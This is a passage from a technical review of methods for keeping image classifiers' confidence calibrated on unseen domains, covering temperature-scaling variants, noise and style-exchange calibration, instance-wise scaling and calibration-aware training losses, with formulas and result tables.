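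Including an easy domain in the calibration pool can offset the effect of a hard one. The shared temperature gave an ECE of 2% to 3% on paintings when the pool contained both doodles and photographs, but 11% to 13% when it contained doodles and no photographs.

Resemblance matters more for the nearest-cluster method. Few photographs are likely to be closest to a cluster of doodles, and including doodles in the pool raised ECE on photographs by only 0.7 points. On infographics, doodles made this method worse, probably because they replaced a more useful domain. Calibration domains should therefore vary in difficulty as well as appearance.

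### A temperature for every image

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, by Yu, Bates and colleagues, starts from the same problem as Wald and colleagues, that good calibration on pooled data can hide poor calibration on each domain. Their main example is ImageNet-C, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C. Its fifteen corruptions at five strengths, together with the uncorrupted images, give 76 domains. They fitted a shared temperature for a 50-layer network on 31 of these domains. On other images from the same domains, the average ECE per domain was 5.8%, but the pooled ECE was only 1.1% because overconfidence on some domains cancelled underconfidence on others.

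Multi-domain temperature scaling has three steps:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature $\hat{T}_k$ on each calibration domain $k$ separately.
2. Label every calibration image with the temperature of its domain, and fit a linear function from the image's features $\Psi(x)$ to that temperature:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\bigl(\langle \Psi(x_{i,k}),\theta\rangle - \hat{T}_k\bigr)^2$$

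3. For a new image $x$, compute the temperature $\langle \Psi(x),\hat{\theta}\rangle$ and divide the logits by it.

Here $K$ is the number of calibration domains and $n_k$ is the number of images in domain $k$. The method resembles the regression of Gong and colleagues, but uses the known domains instead of clusters and fits the function on all the images instead of a few cluster centres. The method doesn't change the predicted class as long as the predicted temperature is positive, which the formula doesn't guarantee. More flexible types of regression hardly improved the results, and the best of them lowered ECE on new domains by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

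Yu and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C, on microscope images of cells from different experiments (RxRx1, part of WILDS), and on landmark photographs divided among many users (GLDv2). The table shows the average ECE (%) per unseen domain for 50-layer networks.

| Data | Calibration domains | Unseen domains | No calibration | Shared temperature | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Clean images, strengths 1 and 5 | Strengths 2 to 4 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
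| ImageNet-C | Clean images, strengths 1 to 4 | Strength 5 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| RxRx1 | 4 experiments | 14 experiments | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| GLDv2 | 30 users | 14 users | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

The RxRx1 result is the most convincing, since the shift is real and only four domains were available for calibration. The results for two other networks were similar. With this method, average confidence was also a useful estimate of accuracy on the new experiments. It was off by 4.8 points, compared with 13.7 for a shared temperature. On all three data sets, the method beat the shared temperature on more than half of the unseen domains and was slightly worse on the rest.

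The first ImageNet-C test is fairly easy, because the calibration set includes a milder and a stronger version of the corruption in every unseen domain. The second requires extrapolating to stronger corruption than any in the calibration set. In this second test, the shared temperature raised ECE for three of the four networks, while multi-domain scaling lowered it for all but one, which had been trained on adversarial and augmented images. That network's ECE rose from 6.4% without calibration to 8.3% with multi-domain scaling and 10.5% with the shared temperature.

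Yu and colleagues also derive a bound on the error in a new domain. The bound is the sum of the average error on the calibration domains, the distance from the target to the closest mixture of those domains, and a term that is small only if one calibrator can work well for both the mixture and the target. The last two terms depend on the target, so nobody can compute the bound in advance.

### When the calibration domains are the training domains

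Choi and colleagues tested both groups' methods in their main experiments, where the calibration images were held-out images from the three training domains. The average ECE in percent was:

| Benchmark | Source-fitted temperature | Nearest cluster | Cluster regression | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9.1 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| VLCS | 14.0 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 13.1 |
| Office-Home | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
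| Digits-DG | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 10.9 |

None of these methods improved on the source-fitted temperature by as much as a point, and several did slightly worse. These results call for some caution because Choi and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method. They attribute the weak results to the large differences between the calibration domains and the target.

Whether the classifier has trained on the calibration domains probably matters at least as much. In their own tests, Yu and colleagues calibrated on domains that the classifier had not trained on: corrupted ImageNet test images, cell images from separate experiments, and landmark photographs from separate users. In their main test, Choi and colleagues fitted every temperature on a domain that the network had trained on, so using a different temperature for each domain or cluster could show little about calibration on an unfamiliar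 domain.

When Choi and colleagues reserved two PACS domains for calibration, accuracy fell by 28 points, and the classifier's ECE on cartoons was still 20% to 26% after calibration with the cluster and multi-domain methods. They don't report this classifier's ECE before calibration, so we can't tell how much the methods helped.

### Retraining the last layers

Temperature scaling uses the labels in the calibration domains only to adjust confidence. Leelar and Kull (2023), in *Generality-Training of a Classifier for Improved Calibration in Unseen Contexts*, also use them to improve the predictions. Their method, CaliGen, gives up the guarantee that the predicted class stays the same:

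1. Fit a temperature on each calibration domain and compute the scaled probabilities $\hat{C}$ for every image in it.
2. Freeze the network up to its features, and insert two new layers between the features and the logits.
3. Train the new layers and the logit layer on the calibration images with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\rho)\,\text{NLL}(\hat{P}, Y) + \rho\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{C}\,\|\,\hat{P})$$

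Here $\hat{P}$ is the set of new probabilities, $Y$ is the true class, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The extra term is meant to give calibration more weight relative to refinement than it has in the ordinary NLL.

Apart from a constant, this loss is the same as ordinary cross-entropy with softened labels. For the picture with logits of 3 for dog, 1 for horse and 0 for house, a temperature of 2 gives probabilities of 63%, 23% and 14%. With $\rho$ set to 0.3, if the picture shows a dog, the training target is 89% dog, 7% horse and 4% house instead of 100% dog. If it shows a horse, the target is 19% dog, 77% horse and 4% house, so training can correct the prediction as well as lower the confidence.

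Leelar and Kull used the same 12 and 60 splits as Gong and colleagues, but added source images to the calibration data so that the classifier would stay calibrated on its source. On DomainNet, their method, CaliGen, had an average ECE of 8.1%, compared with 9.4% for the next best method, Gong and colleagues' ensemble. CaliGen's ECE also varied less between splits, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points compared with 6.6. Its advantage was largest on the hardest targets, clipart in Office-Home and doodles in DomainNet.

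Gong and colleagues' own figure for the nearest-cluster method on DomainNet, 6.4%, is lower than CaliGen's 8.1%. But the classifiers were different, and including source images in the pool may have lowered the cluster methods' temperatures, so it is hard to say which approach is better calibrated.

On average, CaliGen also improved accuracy on unseen domains. The error rate was lowest when $\rho$ was 0.2 or 0.3 and rose at higher values. Calibration was unsatisfactory with $\rho = 0$, which amounts to retraining the last layers with ordinary cross-entropy. Some gain in accuracy is expected because the new layers learn from labelled images in two or three additional domains.

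Leelar and Kull chose $\rho$ by cross-validation, but only from values between 0.2 and 0.8, because more extreme values had not improved calibration in their experiments on these benchmarks. If those experiments included images from the target domain, the choice of $\rho$ used a little information about that domain.

They also tried importance weighting without target data, replacing the target images it normally uses with images from the calibration domains. One such method matched or beat the cluster methods. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the extra domains, and less from how a method divides them.

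*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, with different classification tasks in place of visual domains. The researchers train a single calibrator on many data sets and several language models to predict whether an answer is correct, then test it on data sets not used in training. To check whether the training tasks are varied enough, they project them onto a map together with the new tasks and see whether the new ones fall inside the region that the training tasks cover. By this measure, three language models and ten data sets were enough. The map requires inputs from the new task, so users can detect a poor match only after they have some of those inputs.

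## Can altered or unrelated data stand in for the unseen domain?

Altered or unrelated images can stand in for an unseen domain if the classifier makes many mistakes on them. Fitting a calibrator to these images usually gives a higher temperature than fitting it to ordinary source images. The higher temperature reduces overconfidence on hard target domains, but it tends to make the classifier underconfident on easy ones.

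Altered or unrelated images are much easier to obtain than calibration domains, which require withholding labelled domains from the classifier. Adding noise to existing images takes a few lines of code, and pictures of unrelated things are easy to download.

### Adding noise to the validation images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, proposed the simplest version. They add random noise to the validation images, keep the labels, and fit an ordinary calibrator to the result:

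1. Measure the network's accuracy on the clean validation images, and set ten evenly spaced accuracy levels between chance and that figure.
2. For each level, search for the amount of Gaussian noise that brings the network's accuracy to that level when added to every pixel.
3. Pool the ten copies of the validation set and fit the calibrator to all of them.

They use noise because nobody knows in advance how the target will differ from the source, and they argue that many random changes to an image add up to a roughly Gaussian change. This is hard to accept for sketches, which don't look like noisy photographs, but the noise may not have to resemble the target. It makes the network wrong more often, and if confidence doesn't fall as far as accuracy, the fitted temperature rises.

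How far it rises depends on the strength of the noise. Take an invented two-class classifier that has a logit difference of 3 for every image and gets 90% of the validation images right. If noise lowers its accuracy without changing the logit difference, the fit gives these temperatures:

| Lowest accuracy under noise | Average accuracy over all copies | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 90% | 1.37 |
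| 70% | 80% | 2.16 |
| 50% (chance) | 70% | 3.54 |

Each temperature is right for a target on which the classifier has the accuracy in the middle column. Tomani and colleagues are therefore guessing how hard the target will be when they lower the accuracy all the way to chance.

#### Results with noise

Tomani and colleagues tested the method on image changes other than the noise. For CIFAR-10 they rotated, sheared, shifted and zoomed the images, and for ImageNet they used the standard corruptions, such as blur and fog. They averaged ECE over all these changes, from unaltered images to severely altered ones. The table gives the mean ECE across their networks, in percent.

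| Data | No calibration | Source-fitted temperature | Temperature fitted with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (4 networks) | 22.3 | 15.9 | 9.5 |
| ImageNet (7 networks) | 11.3 | 7.5 | 6.2 |

The gain was much smaller on ImageNet, possibly because the noise was too strong. On CIFAR-10, most of the test changes were strengthened until accuracy fell to chance, so the test images were about as hard as the noisy validation images. On ImageNet, accuracy at the strongest level still averaged about 22% over the corruptions, far above chance for a thousand classes, so the noisy validation images were harder than the test images. For one ImageNet network (VGG19), calibrating on the noisy images gave an ECE of 9.3%, compared with 4.5% with the source-fitted temperature and 5.7% without calibration.

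Tomani and colleagues also tried replacing the Gaussian noise with blur, spatter, speckle and changes in colour saturation. For a CIFAR-10 network, these gave an ECE of 10.2%, compared with 5.3% for Gaussian noise and 15.8% for the source-fitted temperature. They conclude that Gaussian noise better represents shifts in general. However, they describe tuning the strength only for the Gaussian noise, so the other corruptions may have been too weak.

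One test of a natural shift used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Fitting with noise improved every calibrator tried for a 50-layer ImageNet network.

On clean images, however, the temperature fitted with noise gave about the same ECE as no calibration. Isotonic regression avoided this problem, probably because it can adjust very confident predictions, which come mostly from clean images, differently from the rest. But it can change the predicted class, and its accuracy dropped substantially when the validation set was small.

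### Exchanging style and content

Choi and colleagues alter images in a more targeted way. Their method, consistency-guided temperature scaling, relies on an observation from style-transfer research. The early layers of an image network produce one feature map per channel. The mean and spread of each map's values mostly reflect the image's visual style, and what remains after removing them mostly reflects its content.

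For an image $i$ with feature map $z_i$, let $\mu_i$ be the mean and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of the map over all positions in the image. Then

$$z_i = \sigma_i \cdot \underbrace{\frac{z_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}}_{\text{content}} + \mu_i$$

and the pair $(\mu_i, \sigma_i)$ is the style. To show image $i$ in the style of image $j$, one keeps the content and substitutes the other image's mean and deviation:

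$$z_{i \to j} = \sigma_j \cdot \frac{z_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \mu_j$$

Suppose a map has two positions, with values 1 and 3. Its mean is 2, its standard deviation is 1, and its content is (−1, +1). If we replace the mean and standard deviation with 10 and 4, taken from another image, the values become 6 and 14. The second position still has the higher value, but the level and contrast have changed.

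Choi and colleagues pair validation images from the same class and make the exchange after the first block of an 18-layer network. The remaining layers process the altered features as usual. Each pair gives one version of the first image with the second image's style and another with the second image's content, such as a different dog in the same style.

#### The two losses

The method compares the network's prediction for the original image, at temperature $T$, with its predictions for the two altered versions. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in CaliGen:

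$$L_{\text{style}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(T)\,\|\,P_{\text{new style}}\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{content}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(T)\,\|\,P_{\text{new content}}\bigr)$$

The temperature is the one that minimises the average over the validation set of

$$L = \text{NLL} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{style}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{content}}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are fixed weights.

Only the original prediction depends on $T$, so the altered predictions act as fixed targets. If $T$ also rescaled them, a very high temperature would make all the probabilities nearly equal and both divergences would vanish. Suppose the invented classifier is 95% confident in its prediction for an image, and a new style reduces the logit difference from 3 to 1 (73% confidence). A temperature of 3 makes the two predictions identical. If the new style flips the prediction to the other class, no temperature can match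 it, and the divergence keeps falling as $T$ rises and confidence approaches 50%. The NLL then prevents $T$ from rising without limit.

Now suppose half the style exchanges leave the logits unchanged and the other half reduce the difference to 0. With only the style loss added, a weight of 0 gives the source-fitted temperature of 1.37, a weight of 1 gives 1.64, and a weight of 5 gives 1.88. The weight thus influences $T$ much as the strength of the noise does.

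#### Inconsistent predictions are the overconfident ones

The method is based on a preliminary experiment on PACS. Choi and colleagues trained a network on three domains, then tested it on each image from the fourth, both in its own style and in three styles taken from the source domains. Separately, they added noise to the content at four strengths. For each image, they measured how much the logits varied.

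ECE rose with this variation. The network was more overconfident on the 5% of images with the most variable predictions than on the 5% with the most stable ones. This held for changes of style as well as content.

Choi and colleagues present this as evidence that inconsistency causes overconfidence, but the experiment only shows that the two occur together. A third factor, such as the difficulty of the image, could explain both. The method also doesn't match the finding, which is about differences between images. It produces one temperature for all images, so it can't lower confidence only where predictions are unstable. It uses the altered images only to determine how far to raise $T$ overall.

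### Which targets benefit

The method had clearly lower ECE than the source-fitted temperature on three of the four benchmarks, averaged over the four targets in each. ECE was 4.3% versus 9.1% on PACS, 4.8% versus 9.8% on Office-Home, and 6.5% versus 11.1% on Digits-DG. On VLCS it was 12.9% versus 14.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

If the method works by raising $T$, it should improve calibration where the network is very overconfident and worsen it where the network is already close to calibrated. To check this, the next table lists ECE in percent for all sixteen targets, ordered by ECE without calibration. The noise column shows Choi and colleagues' results for Tomani and colleagues' method.

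| Target | No calibration | Source-fitted | Noise | Consistency-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (PACS) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 15.7 | 8.6 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Caltech (VLCS) | 2.3 | 5.4 | 18.3 | 11.3 |
| Photographs (Office-Home) | 6.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Product pictures (Office-Home) | 6.3 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Synthetic digits | 6.8 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 1.9 |
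| Art (PACS) | 11.1 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Art (Office-Home) | 12.2 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Cartoons (PACS) | 12.3 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Pascal (VLCS) | 12.7 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 14.6 | 14.2 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Clipart (Office-Home) | 17.1 | 16.5 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 18.1 | 16.6 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| SUN (VLCS) | 20.7 | 14.6 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| Digits on patterned backgrounds | 23.6 | 21.2 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
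| LabelMe (VLCS) | 32.0 | 29.0 | 23.8 | 24.1 |

The results fit the prediction closely. Consistency-guided scaling worsened calibration on the three targets where the uncalibrated network had an ECE below 3% and improved it on the other thirteen. Adding noise worsened calibration even more on the three easiest targets, but gave the lowest ECE on the four hardest. This is probably because adding noise until accuracy falls to chance raises the temperature more than the exchanges do. On most of the targets in between, the smaller increase from the exchanges worked best.

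Choi and colleagues don't report the temperatures or the direction of the errors, so the underconfidence is an inference, but we can check it for PACS photographs. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfident bins can add at most the network's error rate to the ECE. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 50-layer network classified 97.8% of unseen PACS photographs correctly, an error rate of 2.2%. If the 18-layer network was nearly as accurate, overconfidence can explain only a small part of the 8.6%, and the rest must be underconfidence.

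Choi and colleagues attribute the harm on PACS photographs to pre-training on ImageNet, which fits this explanation. Such cases don't show up in the average over four targets. On PACS, noise gave almost the same average ECE as the source-fitted temperature (9.2% versus 9.1%), although it improved calibration on three targets and made it much worse on the fourth.

#### How much the exchanges contribute

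Choi and colleagues tested a simpler variant that only penalised differences in confidence between two validation images of the same class, without exchanging style and content. This gave an ECE of 6.3% on PACS, 5.3% on Office-Home, 7.0% on Digits-DG and 13.7% on VLCS. The simple penalty achieved about nine tenths of the full method's improvement over the source-fitted temperature on Office-Home and Digits-DG, but less than three fifths on PACS. Separating style from content therefore seems most useful where the domains are themselves styles.

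Using the style loss or the content loss alone worked almost as well as using both. On PACS, style alone gave 5.1% and content alone 5.5%, compared with 4.3% for the combination.

#### Choosing the weights

Choi and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ separately for each benchmark, using its validation set. The NLL on source images is lowest at the source-fitted temperature, so choosing the weights by that NLL would always set them to zero. Choosing nonzero weights requires a criterion that rewards a higher temperature, and any such criterion relies on an assumption about the target.

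For any single target, the validation set contains only source images. But these experiments use each of a benchmark's four domains as the target once and as a source the other three times. If the researchers used the same weights all four times, sketches may have influenced the weights used when sketches were the target. That leak would be small compared with fitting $T$ on sketches, but researchers would not have even that much information about a new hospital.

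### Lowering confidence only on unfamiliar images

No single temperature suits both photographs and sketches, but a calibrator that detected unfamiliar images could raise the temperature for those alone. Three methods try to do this, and each needs an ordinary labelled validation set plus the data in the third column.

| Method | Sign of an unfamiliar image | Additional data | Can change predictions? |
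|---|---|---|---|
| Density-aware calibration | Its features are far from those of training images | Training images | No |
| Atypicality-aware recalibration | Its features are improbable for every class | Training images | Yes |
| Energy-based scaling | The overall level of its logits is low | Unrelated images | No |

#### Distance to the training images

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, object that adding noise to the validation set, which the same first author had proposed earlier, makes a strong assumption about the shift. Density-aware calibration works with unaltered images. At several layers $l$ of the network, it computes the distance $s_l(x)$ from a new image $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images. The temperature for that image is a weighted sum of the distances:

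$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l(x), \qquad w_l \ge 0$$

The method then divides the network's logits by $S(x)$ and passes them to a second calibrator, such as ordinary temperature scaling. The weights $w_l$ can't be negative, because a negative weight would raise confidence on outliers. For example, with $w_0 = 1$ and a weight of 1.5 on a single layer, an image at a distance of 0.3 would get a temperature of 1.45, and one at a distance of 0.8 would get 2.2.

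The method sets its weights by minimising the Brier score on the in-distribution validation set. Some validation images lie further from the training images than others, and the network tends to be wrong more often about the more distant ones. From these modest differences, the method learns how much confidence to remove per unit of distance, then applies the same linear relation to images much further away. It therefore also makes an assumption about the target, that the relation between distance and error continues beyond the source.

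Tomani and colleagues tested twelve networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, averaging ECE over all levels of corruption, including none. Adding the density-aware step to ordinary temperature scaling lowered mean ECE across the networks from 7.3% to 6.1%. Adding it to ensemble temperature scaling, which averages predictions at several temperatures, lowered the mean from 7.0% to 5.6%. The step lowered ECE for 59 of the 60 combinations of network and second calibrator. In the exception, a CIFAR-100 network with an order-preserving calibrator, ECE rose from 11.0% to 15.0%.

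The gain varied a lot. It was 5 points for one CIFAR-100 network with temperature scaling and 0.03 points for another. In-distribution ECE hardly changed, which is the main advantage over fitting one temperature with noise.

The learned weights concentrated on a few layers, and the layer that outputs the logits was never among them. This suggests that earlier layers contain information about reliability that ordinary post-hoc calibrators ignore. Tomani and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of layers is a weak point, because the useful layers differ between networks and data sets.

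#### Atypical images

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, start from the distinction between ambiguous and unusual images. A picture that could equally well show a dog or a horse deserves 50% confidence even if it resembles many training images. An origami animal may get high confidence although the network has never seen anything like it. They define the atypicality of an input $x$ as

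$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y)$$

This is high when the input is improbable for every class $y$. To estimate it, they fit a Gaussian to each class's training features from the layer before the logits, with one covariance shared by all classes.

Among predictions with similar confidence, those for atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. When validation images were grouped by atypicality and a temperature was fitted to each group, the more atypical groups needed higher temperatures. A proof for logistic regression on Gaussian data also shows that overconfidence increases with atypicality. These results all concern unusual inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

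Their calibrator replaces the logit $z_y$ of each class by

$$\phi(a(x))\, z_y + S_y, \qquad \phi(a) = c_2 a^2 + c_1 a + c_0$$

The factor $\phi$ works like an inverse temperature. The offset $S_y$ is a fixed correction for each class, so a task with $K$ classes has $K + 3$ parameters, fitted by minimising the NLL on the validation set. As $\phi$ falls, the network's scores matter less relative to the offsets.

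If the only offset is +1 for horse, the picture with logits of 3 for dog, 1 for horse and 0 for house has new logits of 3, 2 and 0 at $\phi = 1$, and the prediction is still dog. At $\phi = 0.4$ the new logits are 1.2, 1.4 and 0, and the prediction becomes horse. On an unfamiliar domain, the method would therefore favour classes that the network scored too low on the source, whether or not it scores them too low on the target. A quadratic function may also turn upwards outside the range in which it was fitted, which would raise confidence again on very atypical images.

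In a case study, Yuksekgonul and colleagues calibrated a classifier of nine categories of skin condition and compared groups of patients by skin tone. Their method, which did not use the skin tones, had 69% accuracy in its worst group. Ordinary temperature scaling and a separate temperature for each skin tone, neither of which changes predictions, had 63% in their best group. ECE in the worst group was 7.2% with their method, close to the 6.2% that the other two reached in their best group. These are good results for uneven performance within one distribution, but every skin-tone group was present in the validation set, so they aren't evidence about an unseen domain.

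#### Energy

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so a picture with logits of 3, 1 and 0 gets the same 84% confidence as one with logits of 13, 11 and 10. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use the overall level that the softmax discards. They measure it by the free energy, a quantity borrowed from physics:

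$$F(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The free energy is −3.2 for the first picture and −13.2 for the second. Training with NLL tends to lower it for familiar images, so a value nearer zero suggests that an image is unfamiliar or misclassified. In a comparison using a 201-layer network, free energy was better than confidence at separating CIFAR-10 images from photographed house numbers and at separating correct predictions from wrong ones.

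To turn the energy into a temperature, the method needs a set of unrelated images. Roschewitz and colleagues set out the steps:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature $T_0$ on the validation set.
2. Fit one bell curve, $P_1$, to the energies of correctly classified validation images, and another, $P_2$, to those of misclassified validation images together with the unrelated images.
3. Give each image the temperature

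$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(x)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(x))$$

4. Choose $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to minimise the squared error of the probabilities, with a target of zero for every class of an unrelated image.

An image whose energy is typical of correct predictions gets a lower temperature, and one whose energy is typical of mistakes gets a higher one. A limitation of this formula is that the increase is largest for images that resemble the known mistakes and fades for images that resemble nothing in the fit. Suppose $T_0$ is 1.5, the bell curves for correct predictions and mistakes have centres at −12 and −7 with a standard deviation of 2, and both $\theta$ values are 2. An energy of −12 gives a temperature of 1.12, and an energy of −7 gives 1.88. An energy of 0 is more unusual than either, but both curves are close to zero there, so the temperature returns to 1.5.

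Kim and Kwon criticise calibration on noisy validation images because it helps only when the shift is substantial and does harm when there is none. They report that energy-based scaling improves calibration in both cases. It used only the network's last layer and performed about as well as methods that included the density-aware step, sometimes better. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, Kim and Kwon's best results on corrupted images came from combining the two approaches.

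### Adding unrelated images to ordinary temperature scaling

Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, energy-based scaling uses the energy and a set of unrelated images. To find out which of the two matters, Roschewitz and colleagues gave the same images to simpler calibrators. They used photographs of textures for every task, including the medical tasks.

Temperature scaling needs a label for every image, but an unrelated image has no correct class. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore give it a label that assigns a probability of $1/K$ to each of the $K$ classes. They add these images to the validation set and find the temperature $T$ with the lowest NLL as usual. Any confidence above $1/K$ on a texture increases the loss, which pushes $T$ upwards.

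For the same invented classifier, with 100 validation images, a logit difference of 3 and 90% accuracy, adding ten textures with a logit difference of 2 raises the temperature from 1.37 to 1.50, and adding fifty raises it to 1.96. If the network is more confident about the textures, with a logit difference of 3, adding ten raises the temperature to about 1.63. The temperature therefore depends on how overconfident the network is about things it has never seen, which is relevant to an unseen domain, but also on how many textures one adds.

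Roschewitz and colleagues found that the best number of unrelated images varied between data sets. They chose about 10% of the size of the validation set, which balanced calibration on in-distribution and shifted images well for most calibrators and data sets. With that many unrelated images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based scaling, so the images probably matter more than the use of energy.

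The 10% figure came from looking at shifted test data. Using the same share for all eight data sets limits the advantage this could give on any one of them, and the rule needs no further tuning on a new task. But 10% is a value that worked on average over those eight shifts, and the rule still applies the same temperature to every image, however familiar the image is.

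## Can training produce reliable confidence under shift, and does accuracy suffer?

Changing how a network is trained can cut its calibration error on a new domain by half or more, without any target data. Most of that advantage disappears when the baseline is ordinary training followed by temperature scaling fitted on source data. Changing the training can also raise or lower accuracy by several points, while temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged.

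### Losses that restrain confidence

Label smoothing softens the label, so that a network no longer gains from ever higher confidence on training images it already classifies correctly. It takes a small share $\lambda$ of the probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\lambda)\,y_k + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With two classes and $\lambda = 0.05$, the target for a dog picture is 97.5% dog and 2.5% horse, so any confidence above 97.5% raises the loss.

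Entropy regularisation leaves the label alone and rewards uncertainty instead:

$$L = -\log p_y - \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. The entropy $H$ is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable.

Focal loss reduces the weight of images that the network already handles well:

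$$L = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 3$, the incentive to raise $p_y$ is about 40% of the ordinary one when $p_y$ is 50%, and 0.4% when $p_y$ is 90%. Roschewitz and colleagues describe a common version that uses $\gamma = 5$ when $p_y$ is below 20% and $\gamma = 3$ otherwise.

The table compares the three losses on a hypothetical large group of pictures, some of dogs and the rest of horses, that all look the same to the network. It gives the confidence at which each loss is lowest, with $\lambda = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 3$.

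| Share of dogs | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Entropy regularisation | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 88% | 88% | 65% |
| 60% | 60% | 59.5% | 59% | 53% |

Only the ordinary loss is lowest when confidence equals the true share. The other three are lowest at a confidence that is too low for at least some groups, and with focal loss that confidence is far too low for ambiguous pictures. They can still improve calibration because real networks memorise individual training labels and become overconfident, so the two errors partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on the network, the data and the chosen setting.

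Label smoothing and entropy regularisation differ mainly on clear pictures, where only label smoothing noticeably limits the model's confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues found that combining the two gave the best raw probabilities under shift.

A later variant, dual focal loss, replaces $1-p_y$ with $1-p_y+p_j$, where $p_j$ is the highest probability of any wrong class. For a dog picture with $p_y = 60\%$, the new expression equals 0.7 if the highest wrong class is horse at 30%, but 0.45 if the highest wrong class has only 5%. Pictures therefore keep more of their weight when a wrong class has a high probability.

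### Blended and altered training images

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and mixes their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 70% dog and 30% horse gets the label 70% dog, 30% horse. The network learns to give intermediate probabilities to intermediate images, which leaves it fewer opportunities to learn to be nearly certain about every image. PseudoCal also blends images, but it uses target images after training and gives each blend a single label.

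AugMix alters an image in several ways, such as rotating it or changing its colours, and blends the results with the original, keeping the same label. The network is also trained to give similar predictions for different altered versions of an image. AugMix mainly tries to make the network more accurate on unusual images, which closes the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy rather than lowering confidence.

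Zhang and colleagues tested most of these methods on shifted images. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, in percent, without temperature scaling.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1 / 23.5 | 86.8 / 12.2 | 77.5 / 15.0 |
| Label smoothing | 73.7 / 16.4 | 85.9 / 8.3 | 77.4 / 8.6 |
| Focal loss | 72.6 / 13.6 | 87.1 / 6.3 | 74.0 / 7.8 |
| Dual focal loss | 70.2 / 16.2 | 88.0 / 2.7 | 73.5 / 7.0 |
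| Mixup | 75.4 / 14.8 | 88.3 / 2.6 | 75.9 / 3.5 |
| AugMix | 82.5 / 11.0 | 71.0 / 17.0 | 49.1 / 22.2 |

Mixup did best here, greatly reducing ECE on all three data sets and lowering accuracy only on iWildCam. Dual focal loss lowered accuracy by about 4 points on both CIFAR-10-C and iWildCam.

AugMix did best on artificial corruptions and worst on the new hospital and the new cameras. It reduced accuracy by 28 points on iWildCam, and from 52.3% to 27.5% on the satellite images of FMoW. Zhang and colleagues used its default settings, and losses this large suggest that those settings didn't suit the data. After temperature scaling, AugMix had the lowest ECE of the listed methods on FMoW (3.1%), so a researcher who looked only at that measure could easily miss the loss of accuracy.

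### Frequency-aware gradient rectification

Zhang and colleagues' method, frequency-aware gradient rectification, filters fine detail such as texture and noise out of some training images so that the network relies less on that detail as a shortcut. It then limits how much this filtering harms calibration on the source domain.

#### Filtering the images

The filter works like strong JPEG compression. It splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat tone to very fine stripes. It then divides each pattern's strength by a fixed number, rounds the result, and multiplies by the same number. A fine pattern with a strength of 20 and a divisor of 50 disappears, because 0.4 rounds to zero.

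The method filters a random 5% of the images (10% for Office-Home) in each pass through the training data. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR, filtering begins after 200 of the 350 passes, so that they first learn to tell the classes apart.

#### Projecting the gradient

A gradient lists how fast a loss changes with each weight of the network, and training moves the weights a small step against it. This method computes two gradients at every step:

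1. The main gradient $g_m$ comes from the classification loss (dual focal loss) on the mixture of filtered and unfiltered images.
2. The calibration gradient $g_c$ comes from soft-ECE on unfiltered training images.
3. If $g_m \cdot g_c$ is zero or positive, a small step against $g_m$ does not raise the calibration loss, and the method uses $g_m$ unchanged.
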